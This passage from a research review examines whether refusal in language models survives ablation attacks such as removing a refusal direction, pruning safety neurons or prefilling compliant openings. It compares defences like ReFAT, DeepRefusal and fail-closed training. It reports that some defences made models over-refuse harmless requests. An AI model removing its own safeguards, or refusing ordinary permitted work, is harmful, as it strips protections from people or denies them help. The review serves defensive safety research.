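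The edits may also work less well on some architectures. Gemma and OLMo normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of a direction that an edit to the weights has removed. Refusal could then persist because the edit was incomplete, even if the model had no backup mechanism for refusing. When Young adjusted one of the editing methods to account for this, all four Gemma and OLMo models kept less refusal, but the large difference between the two OLMo releases remained.

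Young cites a comparison of 24 open models in which architecture and safety training method, not size, best predicted how easily refusal could be removed. Developers tend to combine their own architectures with their own training methods, so even 24 models may not be enough to separate their effects. A cleaner test would give two architectures the same pretraining and safety training, then apply equivalent ablations to both.

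## Do the data and timing of safety training matter?

Developers usually add refusal late in training, so it might rest on a few small changes that an ablation can easily undo. If pretraining included safety material throughout, or if the material took many different forms, refusal might involve more of the model's computation. But varied training doesn't always protect a skill. In Mizes and colleagues' experiment, only the rats with more varied training lost the automatic sequence after their motor cortex was removed.

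### Six versions of one small model

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety material in the pretraining data helps refusal survive directional ablation. They used six versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 from an earlier project called Safety Pretraining. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after ablation, and ChatGPT-5 judged whether each reply was a refusal.

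| Pretraining data | Effect of the ablation on refusal |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Lost refusals |
| Only text rated safe | Lost refusals |
| Safe text, plus harmful passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones | Lost many refusals |
| The same, plus tags that mark harmful text | Small loss |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus dialogues in which a request meets a refusal | Smaller loss than without the dialogues |
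| All of these together | Smallest loss |

The version with rewritten passages but no tags or dialogues refused more harmful requests than any other version before the edit, but many of those refusals disappeared after it. Every version rarely refused harmless requests, so the robust ones weren't just refusing everything.

Filtering could in principle also protect a model by leaving it with no harmful answers to give once it stops refusing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found that this is hard. They trained small models on invented medical facts, leaving out every statement that answered a request for a way to cause harm. The models could still infer such answers from facts about side effects. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes largely prevented this, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

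Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is among the easiest to undo. However, they tested no version with refusal dialogues but without the rewritten text, and adding the dialogues to that text made refusal more robust. They also propose that the full recipe spreads safety signals across more of the model's internal representation, but they infer this from the replies and did not measure the spread. The edit may instead have used a less effective direction in some versions, because the method the paper describes for choosing the direction discards the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, which Arditi and colleagues used.

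Some of the full recipe's advantage may come from late training, since the names of the released models suggest that its mix of fine-tuning data differed from that of the other five. The sample is also small, and the paper gives no error bars. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, a test with 50 of them has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Qwen3 14B lost no refusals in the same test, so this recipe is not the only way to survive this edit.

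### How far to trust the judges

To choose a judge, Agnihotri and colleagues had two people label 200 replies, ten from each of 20 models (the six versions and four other models, each with and without the edit). The two people agreed on 195 replies. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with theirs at about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for keyword matching. The correlation compares counts for each model, so a judge could score well even if it mislabelled individual replies, as long as its errors cancelled out.

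Keyword matching tended to count too many refusals because it included replies that contained stock disclaimers but otherwise answered the question. That could make refusal seem to survive an ablation that had removed it. Some smaller model judges missed indirect refusals. Models were also unreliable judges of their own replies. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classed nearly all of their family's replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not.

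Young cites another comparison with human labels, in which keyword matching had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 and the best model judges about 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In Young's own experiments, keyword counts agreed with a model judge when averaged across models, but differed from it by an average of 7 percentage points on individual models. An error of that size could change the order of the SmolLM2 versions.

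### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation for why late safety training is fragile. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and call this shallow safety alignment. For example, Llama-2 7B chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

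When the researchers then made the base version begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned during pretraining how a reply continues after such an opening, so safety training only has to make the opening likely.

The probability of a particular harmful reply is a product:

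P(reply) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token).

Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so their product is 0.45. If safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0009 even though the second factor is still 0.9. But if the model does produce that first token, it will probably continue.

To see whether real models follow this pattern, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

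D = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the chat and base models give to each possible next token. D is zero when the two models agree completely. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

Ordinary safety training provides little training signal to change the later tokens of a reply. Human-written example replies rarely start helping with a crime and then refuse. When training rewards or penalises the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalised.

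Even at the end of training, different data can make a model less likely to continue a reply that has begun harmfully. Llama-2 7B chat did so in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on the length of the harmful opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on 256 harmful requests, many of them paired with replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and the rate fell to between 3% and 5%. The order of the examples may matter as well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting safety preferences in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard preference training did, with a similar gain well into the reply.

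Neither study ablated refusal. "Deep" here refers to positions in the reply, not layers of the network. A model that can return to refusing at any point in its reply has more chances to recover from a bad start. But if it uses the same refusal direction each time, removing that direction would block refusal at every point.

Refusal also seems to be shallower than the recognition of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open a model's turn and inserted them partway through its reply. The model's internal state at those markers distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly as the reply went on.

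### Longer refusals

Stock refusals are short and similar, which might make them easy to remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models to give longer refusals. Each of their 4,289 example refusals describes the topic neutrally, declines the request and explains the ethical reasons. The team then removed one direction from each original and retrained model, and tested them all on 550 harmful questions.

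| Model | Refusals | Refusal rate before → after | MMLU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Original | 100.0% → 20.7% | 47.5 → 46.8 |
| | Longer | 100.0% → 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 93.1% → 15.1% | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| | Longer | 100.0% → 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Original | 93.8% → 13.6% | 60.9 → 59.6 |
| | Longer | 100.0% → 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Ablation lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models and by 3 to 9 points in the retrained ones. It also did more damage to general ability in two of the three retrained models. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other functions, so an edit could no longer remove it cleanly.

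The refusal rates may be too high, because the judge classified replies only as safe or unsafe. A longer refusal opens with a neutral description of the topic. If the ablation removed the refusal and left only that description, the judge would probably still classify the reply as safe. The second judge, a safety classifier, has the same weakness. For the three retrained models, it classified 89% to 95% of replies as safe after the ablation.

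The comparison also lacks a control for the amount of refusal training. The retrained models were trained on thousands more refusals than the originals, which might explain some of their robustness. Fine-tuning another copy of each model on the same requests with short refusals would show how much the additional training contributes.

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the longer refusals spread the safety signal. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average internal states for harmful and harmless requests. Ablation reduced this distance by 26% to 38% in the original models and by 10% to 18% in the retrained ones. But distance alone can't explain why refusal survived, because after ablation the retrained Llama-2 refused far more often than the original even though its distance was smaller (61 versus 83).

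Whatever the mechanism, these models learned their longer refusals at the very end of training, so refusal doesn't have to be taught early to withstand the removal of one direction. (Some researchers go further and ablate the model during training.)

### Early against late

No published experiment seems to have given models equal amounts of the same safety data at different times and then ablated refusal. Several studies from 2026 vary the timing but test the models in other ways.

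In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data and model size as the Safety Pretraining project. They introduced the rewritten passages, refusal dialogues and tags at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model saw only safe text. When the models generated text in the usual way, those given the added data from 20% or 60% were generally the safest. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, those given it from 20% did best.

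Starting safety training at the beginning was better only when the researchers used the tags to discard continuations that the model predicted would be harmful. It also made safe and harmful text easier to distinguish using the model's internal activity, but that did not guarantee safer behaviour in ordinary use.

The models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data, so the experiment changed timing and amount together. Sam and colleagues point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

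Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that data added late in training can give most of the benefit of data added early. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. On multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The gap largely persisted after all the models received the same fine-tuning. Adding the documents only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the base model's training, gave most of the benefit with about a tenth as much synthetic text. They also added the same 500-million-token mix either in midtraining or in the final 1% of training, which nearly isolates the effect of timing but compares only two late points.

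A little contrary training can also undo what a model learned earlier. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models of up to about 110 billion parameters to choose ships for a fictional trading company. During midtraining, the largest model read 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

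Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

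## Can a model be trained so that refusal survives ablation?

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing, but hardly at all for having a second way to refuse. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, and for a refusal the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired words. Suppose p is already 0.99. The loss is then 0.01, and a second mechanism for producing the same refusal would improve almost nothing. But if the developers switch off the main mechanism during training and p drops to 0.05, the loss jumps to 3.0. Any other part of the network that can contribute to a refusal now lowers the loss, so training strengthens it. (Unused gene copies decay for a similar reason.)

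Several research groups have therefore damaged models on purpose while teaching them to refuse.

### Random damage

The oldest method of this kind is dropout, which Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2014 as a way to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely. At each training step, dropout sets each neuron's output to zero with probability p and divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p to keep the average total the same. If ten neurons each contribute 1 and p is 0.2, about eight survive and contribute 1.25 each, for a total of about 10. After training, all the neurons stay on.

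Dropout discourages a network from relying on any single neuron, but it removes neurons at random, which rarely resembles a targeted ablation. Suppose refusal depends on ten particular neurons and the dropout rate p is 0.15. The chance that all ten drop out together is 0.15¹⁰, about six in a billion, so the model would almost never have to refuse without them during training. Dropout also does little to a refusal direction that thousands of neurons write to, because the remaining neurons are scaled up and still supply the full signal on average.

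### Training without the refusal direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction itself during training. Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. For a random share of the harmful examples, it removes the refusal direction from the residual stream, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every four training steps.

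The original Llama-3 8B complied with 53.3% of harmful requests when its refusal direction was removed. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered this only to 50.8%, while ReFAT lowered it to 10.4%, close to the ReFAT model's 7.6% without ablation. ReFAT lowered the rate from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. In a few sample replies, ablation still made the ReFAT model open in the same jaunty tone as the ablated original, but the model then declined the request.

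For each example, an earlier method called latent adversarial training searches for the disturbance to the model's internal activity that most encourages a harmful answer, rather than targeting a known direction. It then trains the model to refuse despite that disturbance. By Yu and colleagues' count, the search brings each update to 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with 1.5 and 1 for ReFAT. When they removed the refusal direction from a Llama-3 8B trained this way, the model still complied with 45.0% of harmful requests.

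Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced a third method, DeepRefusal. It calculates the direction once, from the original model. During fine-tuning, it randomly selects layers and, separately, token positions, each with probability p, and removes the direction only where both are selected, so p = 0.5 affects about a quarter of the places. DeepRefusal also trains on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, as Qi and colleagues had done. In Llama-3 8B, harmful compliance after directional ablation fell from 92.5% to 0.2%.

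### A bottleneck can move

Fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity, so the direction that controlled refusal in the original model may no longer control it in the finished one. Xie and colleagues therefore tested both the old direction and a fresh one calculated from the finished model. They also varied p in Llama-3 8B:

| p during training | Harmful compliance, old direction removed | Harmful compliance, fresh direction removed | Harmless requests refused by the intact model |
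|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Training at p = 0.3 mostly moved refusal to a different direction, where it was about as fragile as before. Refusal therefore survived removal of the old direction almost completely, but not removal of the fresh one. It survived the removal of either direction only at p = 0.5 and above.

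The bottleneck also moved in Llama-2 7B, even at p = 0.5. Removing the old direction from the finished model produced no harmful compliance, while removing a newly extracted one produced a harmful compliance rate of 36.9%. Ordinary refusal training had a similar effect, with rates of 20.7% for the old direction and 73.3% for a new one. So a test that reuses an old direction can exaggerate the robustness of almost any model that has been trained further, whether or not that training involved ablation.

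ReFAT recalculates the refusal direction during training, which should prevent refusal from moving to a new direction. But when Xie and colleagues tried this in DeepRefusal, the trained model still complied 75.8% of the time after they removed a newly calculated direction. They found that the recalculated directions were unstable and often controlled refusal poorly. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. The evidence for ReFAT therefore comes mainly from the paper that introduced it.

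### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong approached the problem by blocking the old escape routes as well as the current one. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from engineering, where it describes a safety system that denies access when part of it breaks. Their method has four steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
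2. Add this direction to a list, and remove everything along any listed direction from the residual stream, at every layer and token position.
3. With these directions missing, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. With nothing missing, train it to keep answering 4,700 harmless requests as the original model did.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

They then keep the version that complied least with a small separate set of harmful prompts.

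The listed directions need not be at right angles, so removing them one after another would not work. Take r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a stream of (3, 4, 5). Removing r₁ gives (0, 4, 5), but then removing r₂ gives (−1.92, 1.44, 5), which again has a component along r₁. Coalson and Hong instead remove the whole space that the directions span:

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space. In the example, this gives (0, 0, 5).

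To test whether joint removal mattered, the researchers trained a second Llama-3 8B in the same way, except that each round removed only the newest direction. When they added the learned directions one at a time, five of the ten reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80% in both models. But when they removed all ten from the model trained with joint removal, which is the Llama-3 8B described earlier, its compliance with harmful requests reached only 1%. In the second model, harmful compliance rose steadily from 0% to 97% as they removed more directions.

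The second model could always use an earlier direction during training, so it never had to refuse with all of them ablated at once. This comparison is the clearest evidence that several directions that can induce refusal are not enough to make refusal robust.

If the first model still refuses with all ten directions removed, something other than those directions must be producing the refusals, so the 1% result does not show that the model has ten spare mechanisms. Only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds of training produced mechanisms, perhaps nonlinear ones, that a search for directions can't capture. The test also repeated the same ablations the model had been trained on.

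### Searching the finished model again

A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction. Coalson and Hong did this in an appendix for four models, using the averaging method of Arditi and colleagues and the optimisation method. The table gives their results for two of the models and the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model answered without ablation. "Recovery training" is Qi and colleagues' method on its own.

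| Model | Training | Harmful compliance, averaged direction removed | Harmful compliance, optimised direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Original | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| | Recovery training | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| | Latent adversarial | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| | DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| | Fail-closed | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 60.0% | 44.0% | 100% |
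| | Recovery training | 42.5% | 22.5% | 100% |
| | Latent adversarial | 0.0% | 0.5% | 74% |
| | DeepRefusal | 9.0% | 6.5% | 62% |
| | Fail-closed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76% |

Fail-closed training passes this test fairly well. In three of the four models, removing a newly found direction never raised compliance above 1.5%. In Llama-3 8B, however, removing one raised it to 17%, whereas removing all ten old directions together had raised it to only 1%. Some of that model's refusal had evidently come to depend on a direction that training had not removed. The researchers removed the newly found directions one at a time, so removing several together might raise compliance further.

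Recovery training involves no ablation, but it made Llama-3 8B about as resistant to ablation as fail-closed training did. This may be because the model had become so cautious that it answered only 26% of the harmless requests (last column). When Xie and colleagues applied a similar recipe to the same model, it refused far fewer harmless requests (first row of the earlier table), and harmful compliance was 77.7% after a fresh direction was removed.

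Comparisons within a paper are much safer than comparisons between papers, which used different prompts and judges, and not always the same trained copy of a model. For DeepRefusal in Llama-3 8B, Xie and colleagues reported 0.2% after removing a freshly averaged direction, and 0.0% for two types of direction based on Wollschläger and colleagues' work. These figures are far below those that Coalson and Hong obtained. For latent adversarial training in the same model, the three papers give 45.0%, 51.5% and 91.0%.

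### Redundancy among neurons

Other researchers have tried to build redundancy into a model's neurons. SafeNeuron, a method from early 2026, identifies neurons associated with safety and freezes their weights, then trains the rest of the model to refuse. The frozen neurons remain active during training, though, so the model can still use them to refuse.

Two later methods silence these neurons instead. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) call theirs Distributed Safety Alignment in *No Single Neuron of Failure*. They estimate how much silencing each feed-forward neuron would weaken refusal and, by default, keep the top 8,000 silent throughout training. They also apply 15% dropout to the others to make refusal less likely to concentrate in a new small group.

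In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) silence the chosen neurons only while training the model to refuse harmful requests. On harmless requests, they leave those neurons active and train the model to match the answers of a frozen copy of the original. They cite research on children whose language functions shifted to the right side of the brain after early damage to the left, but they don't suggest that language models reorganise in the same way.

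Xie, Shi and colleagues pruned feed-forward neurons whose activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested the models on 313 harmful requests. These are the numbers with which each model complied after the most extensive pruning:

| Model | Original | Ordinary safety tuning | SafeNeuron | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
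| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |

Ordinary safety tuning made refusal much more resistant to pruning in Llama-3.2-3B, but barely did so in Qwen2.5-14B. Nobody could have predicted this from the intact models' behaviour, since the tuned Llama complied with two of the 313 requests before pruning and the tuned Qwen with none. As with the rats in Mizes and colleagues' experiment, the difference appeared only after the damage. The reason for it is unknown. Small differences in the table mean little, because Ying and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the original Llama-3.2-3B and counted 236 harmful replies instead of 176.

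Ying and colleagues also checked whether training had moved refusal to another removable group of neurons. They repeated the search for safety neurons on each finished model and pruned whatever it found. Across ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this produced between 1 and 44 harmful replies, compared with 80 to 279 for the originals. Xie, Shi and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly, each time choosing the neurons that contributed most, and refusal survived two rounds. Different neurons, in different layers, took over after each round.

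### Is deliberate damage necessary?

These results don't by themselves show that silencing neurons made the difference, because the models also received more refusal training. The two papers' controls support opposite conclusions.

Ying and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways and counted its harmful replies after pruning. The model gave 220 when no neurons were silenced during training, 209 when random neurons were silenced, and 2 when the same number of chosen neurons were silenced. Two other models showed the same pattern, so nearly all of the benefit came from the choice of neurons.

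Xie, Shi and colleagues reduced harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B from 279 to 9 by training it with two kinds of damage, silencing and dropout. Training with only one kind, or plain fine-tuning with neither, left between 21 and 38 harmful replies, so most of the improvement required neither silencing nor dropout.

The difference may lie in the amount and kind of ordinary training. Mask2Shield uses only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and a very low learning rate, which may be too little to change how a model refuses unless the usual neurons are missing. Deliberately removing those neurons would then make a small amount of training more effective, while heavier ordinary training could sometimes spread refusal widely enough on its own. A fair test would apply both methods to the same model with the same data.

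### Damage that training did not include

Neuron-level training often protects refusal even when a different method chooses which neurons to remove. Ying and colleagues retrained four models and tested them with a different pruning method, which removes neurons in five rounds. On one standard set of harmful requests, compliance after the last round was at most 6%, compared with an average of about 96% for the original models. Xie, Shi and colleagues also tested two selection methods they had not used in training. Harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 238 to 9 with one method and from 87 to 4 with the other.

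Distributed Safety Alignment gave Qwen2.5-7B little protection against directional ablation. After Xie, Shi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the original model complied with 299 of the 313 requests, and the version with Distributed Safety Alignment complied with 289. Training had spread refusal over many neurons, but those neurons apparently still acted through a shared bottleneck. The bottleneck is not inevitable, because in Llama-3.2-3B the same training reduced harmful replies after directional ablation from 133 to 17, although ordinary safety tuning alone reduced them to 55. Ying and colleagues did not test Mask2Shield against directional ablation.

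Training against the removal of directions seems to give some protection against the loss of neurons. Coalson and Hong pruned safety-related neurons from the original and fail-closed versions of four of their models. Three of the originals reached at least 85% harmful compliance while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tests. The fail-closed versions generally had to lose about 19% of their accuracy before compliance passed 85%, and the fail-closed Llama-3 8B reached only 78% compliance after losing nearly 25%. The judge only matched the opening words of replies, so some of this compliance may have been garbled text.

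Mask2Shield also made it hard to remove refusal without damaging the model more generally. After Ying and colleagues pruned the 5% of feed-forward neurons most associated with safety from their trained Llama-3.2-1B, only 18 of 313 replies were harmful, but a judge model classified 68% of the replies as valid text. After they pruned 10%, it classified none as valid.

Training that protects refusal against ablation does not always protect it against other attacks. When a reply had already begun with agreement, the fail-closed Llama-3 8B continued harmfully in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases, although the rate was at most 5.5% in three other models. In a similar test on Llama-3 8B, DeepRefusal had a rate of 0.4%, but this rose to 83.7% when Xie, Zhang and colleagues left out the training examples that start harmfully. Models appear to need separate training to refuse without a particular direction and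 to return to a refusal partway through a reply.

### The costs of built-in redundancy

A model trained to refuse harmful requests while damaged can lower its loss by refusing more of everything, so all these methods need something to discourage refusals of harmless requests. When Ying and colleagues left out the part of Mask2Shield that preserves harmless answers, the pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B gave no harmful replies, but 73 of its 100 answers to grade-school mathematics problems contained refusal phrases. With that part restored, the pruned model gave two harmful replies, and none of its mathematics answers contained refusal phrases.

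Coalson and Hong saw the same trade-off when they varied the weight given to harmless requests in Gemma 2 2B. With no weight, the model answered 40.8% of harmless requests, and prompts designed to get past its refusals succeeded 0.1% of the time. With the highest weight they tried, those figures rose to 94.5% and 1.8%, which is a good trade. But even their chosen setting made some models answer fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The share that Llama-2 7B answered fell from 72% to 46%, and the share for Gemma 2 9B fell from 100% to 76%. For Qwen2.5-14B it rose slightly, from 94% to 96%. DeepRefusal has a similar trade-off, since the settings that protected refusal best also made Llama-3 8B refuse more harmless requests (see the table of p values).

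General ability usually declined less. Fail-closed training lowered average accuracy on six standard tests by less than one percentage point in all five models. DeepRefusal left Llama-3 8B's MMLU score almost unchanged but lowered the model's conversation quality score from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Mask2Shield lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy in grade-school mathematics from 33.2% to 26.5%, but several Qwen and Llama models improved on at least some tests. Xie, Shi and colleagues report no loss of ability in any of the language models they trained, and Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score rose from 73.6% to 80.7%.

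Nearly all of these models had at most 14 billion parameters and no special training in step-by-step reasoning. Coalson and Hong caution that models with such training may refuse through different, possibly nonlinear mechanisms, to which their method might not apply directly.

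## Does a removed behaviour come back?

A behaviour that disappears after an ablation can return on three timescales. Within a single forward pass, later layers may restore part of what the ablation removed, which is called self-repair. During a long answer, the model reads the words it has already written and can correct itself, even though its weights stay the same. Further training changes the weights, and other parts of the network can learn the lost function.

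A deployed model with fixed weights has only the first two, whereas an injured brain keeps learning.

### Recovery while writing an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether a model can return to a question while something keeps pushing it off topic. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping. At every token of the reply, they added a direction for an unrelated topic to the residual stream:

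h′ = h + b·v,

where v is the direction and b the strength of the push. Undisturbed answers scored about 90 out of 100 for relevance. For each topic, the researchers chose a strength intended to lower the first attempt to an average of 30.

A judge model split each reply into attempts wherever the model being tested explicitly started again, for example with "Wait, that's not right". A reply counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies and improved in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The researchers call this kind of recovery Endogenous Steering Resistance. In one reply, steering the model towards body positions made it explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the new explanation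 still mentioned a law of optics.

Llama-3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) each recovered less than 1% of the time. Size may not be the reason, since the models also differ in architecture and training. The measure also misses recoveries in which a model returns to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to catch these, but it flagged many that a human rater did not.

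Without the push, no model started again in 7,892 replies, so the push caused the restarts. Directions derived from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in the 70B model, so the result did not depend on how the researchers obtained the directions.

Reading off-topic text is enough to prompt a correction, so the model need not have detected the push internally. When the researchers gave a copy without the push the beginning of an off-topic reply, it started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always improved. The push makes correction harder. Under it, the model started again in only 2% to 3% of replies to the same requests, and about half of those restarts helped.

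Once the model had corrected itself, its own on-topic words could have kept it on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and compared three kinds of text written under the push. Text with no helpful opening scored 8.7, text that continued an on-topic opening scored 30.4, and text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement, and they do not establish what caused the rest. Selection could explain some of it, because the third group came from replies in which the model had recovered, while the second group was not selected for success.

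Ablating 26 internal features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features of similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. The self-correction features contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still occurred without them.

Telling the 70B model to stop and return to the subject when it noticed a digression raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its recovery rate to 14.8%. The share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also increased restarts but not the success rate. The researchers tried only one training recipe, and it did not include the push.

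In all of these cases, the model resisted an added disturbance that pushed it in the wrong direction, while the components that answer the question stayed intact. After directional ablation, a model that reconsidered partway through a reply would still lack its refusal direction. The 3.8% rate is therefore not evidence of how often an ablated refusal would return partway through a reply. The study also did not test harmful requests.

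### Retraining a damaged model

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied three models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, that had learned to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They permanently removed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, then repeated the original training.

The F1 score combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct, and equals 1 for perfect performance. DistilBERT's score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. That is fast, but the model had needed only three passes to learn the task originally. We cannot conclude from the speed alone that any of the old skill remained without a comparison to a similarly damaged model that had never learned the task.

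The evidence from DistilGPT2 is weaker. Removing the chosen neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 0.219. Retraining then raised the score to 0.507, well above the original, so some of the apparent recovery probably came from the model learning what it had not finished learning in the first round of training.

The function returned partly in different layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining it held 9%, and the layer two layers earlier held the most, with 20%. Some of that shift was inevitable, because the pruning had removed more neurons from the late layers. In GPT-2, the responsive neurons spread more evenly across the network.

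Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to something related. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over, but warn that a neuron's old and new roles are only loosely linked.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, prevented the damaged parts of their model from recovering. The model was OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. They looked for the experts whose loss most affected grammar or meaning, overwrote those experts' weights with random numbers, and froze them. They then trained only the undamaged experts, using everyday conversations meant to resemble speech therapy for aphasia.

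They measured grammar by how often the model chose the correct sentence from a pair, where guessing scores 50%. They measured meaning by how closely the model's ratings of sentence similarity correlated with human ratings.

| State of the model | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.4% | 0.57 |
| Damaged | 57.4% | 0.09 |
| Retrained on 25% of the conversations | 63.0% | 0.10 |
| Retrained on 50% | 63.4% | 0.11 |
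| Retrained on 75% | 64.5% | 0.12 |
| Retrained on all of them | 65.4% | 0.21 |
| Retrained on examples of the test task instead | 98.9% | 0.62 |

The grammar and meaning columns come from two models damaged in different ways. All the conversations restored about 44% of the lost grammar score and 25% of the lost meaning score. A quarter of the data provided most of the grammar gain, but nearly three quarters of the meaning gain came with the last quarter of the data.

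Training on the test task did much better, but its grammar score of 98.9% is far above what the intact model could do, so it reflects new learning rather than the return of an old ability. The conversations may also have taught the model something new. Wang, Sun and colleagues don't report results for an intact model trained on the same data, so we can't tell how much. The experiment does show that undamaged experts can do some of the work of the lost ones.

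### When fast relearning is evidence

Researchers often treat quick recovery as a sign that an intervention hid an ability without erasing it. The idea is most common in work on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen information. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a typical result, in which the accuracy of the model Yi-6B on the chosen material fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning and returned to 78.2% after retraining.

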